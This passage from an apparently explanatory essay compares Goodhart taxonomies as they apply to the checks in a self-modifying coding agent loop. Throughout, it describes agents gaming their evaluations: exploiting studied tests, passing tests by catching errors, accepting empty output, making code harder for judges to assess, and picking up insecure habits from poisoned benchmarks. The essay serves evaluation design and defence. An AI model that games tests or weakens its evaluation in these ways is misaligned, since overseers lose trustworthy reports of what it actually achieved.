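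If the whole run is treated as a single act of optimisation, its move from slow, thorough programs to fast, incomplete ones can fairly be called extremal. Manheim and Garrabrant allow for this treatment by counting evolutionary selection as a form of selection pressure. The label then applies to the run and not to any particular change, so it doesn't help determine what a check should reject in round three.

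### Failures outside the four variants

By Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the relation between a measure and its goal to collapse. Several problems with checks don't meet this definition.

The four categories most often stop being informative when a check rejects a good change. All four describe ways for a score to look better than it should, so they mainly help to explain false acceptances. A check that rejected every change would avoid all four, but the agent would never improve. A Goodhart effect can cause a false rejection, for instance when the current version of the agent got a lucky score that better candidates fail to match. Defending against Goodhart effects can also cause false rejections, because operators who have been fooled by luck or shortcuts tend to demand stronger evidence.

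Undecidability is a different kind of limit, because Moser and colleagues' Theorem 1 holds even when the score matches the goal exactly and optimisation has no gap to widen.

The goal itself can also change. If the coding agent's maintainers decide that readable fixes now matter more than fast ones, the old score is wrong even if no one has optimised against it. To fix this, they need to write a new score and re-grade the archive.

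A benchmark can also be corrupt before the first round begins. Roesner and Kohno (2026) showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* that when a third party tampers with benchmarks, self-modifying coding agents can pick up insecure habits that carry over to other tasks.

A check can therefore resist all four variants and still be bad. This is consistent with the taxonomy, which Garrabrant introduced as a list of "at least" four mechanisms.

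### Objections to the taxonomy

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a post responding to Garrabrant's original list, objects that regressional Goodhart isn't really Goodhart's law. Height is an imperfect guide to basketball ability, so the tallest person will probably not be the best player. But if average ability rises with height across the whole range, choosing by height doesn't make height a worse guide than it already was.

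The results on tails suggest that the objection holds in some cases but not others. When errors are independent and normal, stricter selection keeps raising the true value, and "imperfect measurement" describes the problem well. When the error is heavy-tailed, stricter selection eventually lowers the true value, which is what people usually mean by Goodhart's law. The name matters little to the operator of a loop, because accepting a gain that is only luck is a false acceptance in either case.

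The post also objects that the adversarial category is too broad, and that it is defined by agents while the others are defined by statistics. Mixing definitions makes it hard to show that the categories cover every case without overlapping. The post still accepts the mix as probably the best anyone can do. In a reply, Manheim agrees that the adversarial category was less clear than the rest. He says he found in later work that every failure involving several agents is one of the single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

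The post divides the broad category into two ways of setting a bad incentive. The highest possible reward can go to something the designer doesn't want, or it can be in the right place while the smaller incentives on the way there point in the wrong direction. The second describes Moser and colleagues' ten-task run better than any of the four variants. A program that solved all ten tasks quickly would have both the best score and the best true value, but the loop goes wrong because the small steps that raise the score lead away from that program.

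Papers also use the terms differently. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) uses "regressional" for a correlation that breaks at the optimum, which is closer to what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal. Gao and colleagues treat causal Goodhart as a generalisation of the regressional variant. Anyone who reports a regressional failure should therefore state whether the gain disappeared on re-scoring, since readers can't infer this from the label.

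### Rival typologies

Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, starts from the operators' mistaken beliefs. The typology assumes a chain of causes in which an intervention affects a target, and the target affects a measurement. People can be wrong about three things:

- the structure, meaning which variables affect which others;
- the function, meaning how strongly and in what shape one variable affects another;
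- the randomness, meaning how the unexplained variation is distributed.

Each belief may have been wrong from the start, may have become outdated, or may have been correct until the intervention itself upset it. This gives nine combinations. Applied to the coding agent and the ten-task run, the scheme gives the following results:

| Failure | Label among the four variants | Mistaken belief |
|---|---|---|
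| A lucky score wins | Regressional | Randomness: the noise is larger than the operators think |
| Less reading leads to more broken code | Extremal | Function: saving time helps only up to a point |
| Catching errors passes tests | Causal | Structure: an edit can affect the score without fixing bugs |
| The proposer exploits tests it has studied | Adversarial | Any of the three, outdated because the proposer adapted |
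| Fast successes replace slow ones | Unclear, perhaps extremal | Function: more tasks solved in time need not mean more solved |

The scheme covers the ten-task run. It also covers the results on tails, because mistaking a heavy-tailed error for a light-tailed one is a mistake about randomness. It doesn't require guessing the proposer's intent. It also exposes an ambiguity in the regressional variant. Mateusz equates that variant with a direct path from the intervention to the measurement, which is a matter of structure, but lists regression to the mean among the mistakes about randomness. Re-scoring removes the error due to randomness but not the structural one.

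The main weakness of Mateusz's scheme for self-modifying agents is that it concentrates on people who learn by observation and then intervene once. A self-modification loop intervenes and learns in every round, and Mateusz leaves continuous learning to future work. Applying the scheme also requires knowing what the operators believed, which may be unclear when a program accepts changes by a fixed rule that nobody has thought about for months.

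Other typologies sort failures by the repair they need. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flaws in the reward, which require changing what the agent is rewarded for, from bugs in the environment, which require a fix or an explicit rule. It describes the boundary as fuzzy, because the reward and the environment together define the task. A test suite that accepts empty output could count as either a reward flaw or an environment bug.

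*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* distinguishes two regimes by whether the agent's behaviour weakens the evaluation. In the "Goodhart regime", the agent shifts effort from what the evaluation doesn't measure to what it does, so measuring more improves the outcome. In the "Campbell regime", the agent also spends effort on making its work harder to assess. Adding measurements may then help less, because the agent can weaken those too. The paper offers its claims about the second regime as conjectures, but the distinction is useful for human review and judge models, where an agent can make its code harder to read without changing the check.

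### What the four categories still do well

The four variants work best as a list of things to test for. Each has a different test, and the tests prevent wasted work, such as scoring a candidate 36 times when its gain comes from a flaw in the grader. None of the rival schemes comes with experiments on self-modifying agents showing that it leads to better repairs.

The categories are also useful before a run, because operators can prepare for some failures more than others. Demski and Garrabrant consider regressional Goodhart the easiest to beat and recommend "just use Bayes". In a loop, this means shrinking each measured gain according to its noise, which operators can estimate in advance by scoring the unchanged agent several times. They can't estimate an extremal failure from ordinary runs, so they need to plan tests under other conditions. For causal failures, they can look for ways to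 pass the tests without doing the work, and for adversarial ones, they can decide what the proposer can see.

A failure's category label is more useful when recorded with how much the change reduced true value, whether the gain survived re-scoring, which repair removed it, and how many rounds passed before a similar failure appeared. With that record, two people can agree on how to respond to an empty-output trick even if they disagree about whether it was causal or adversarial.
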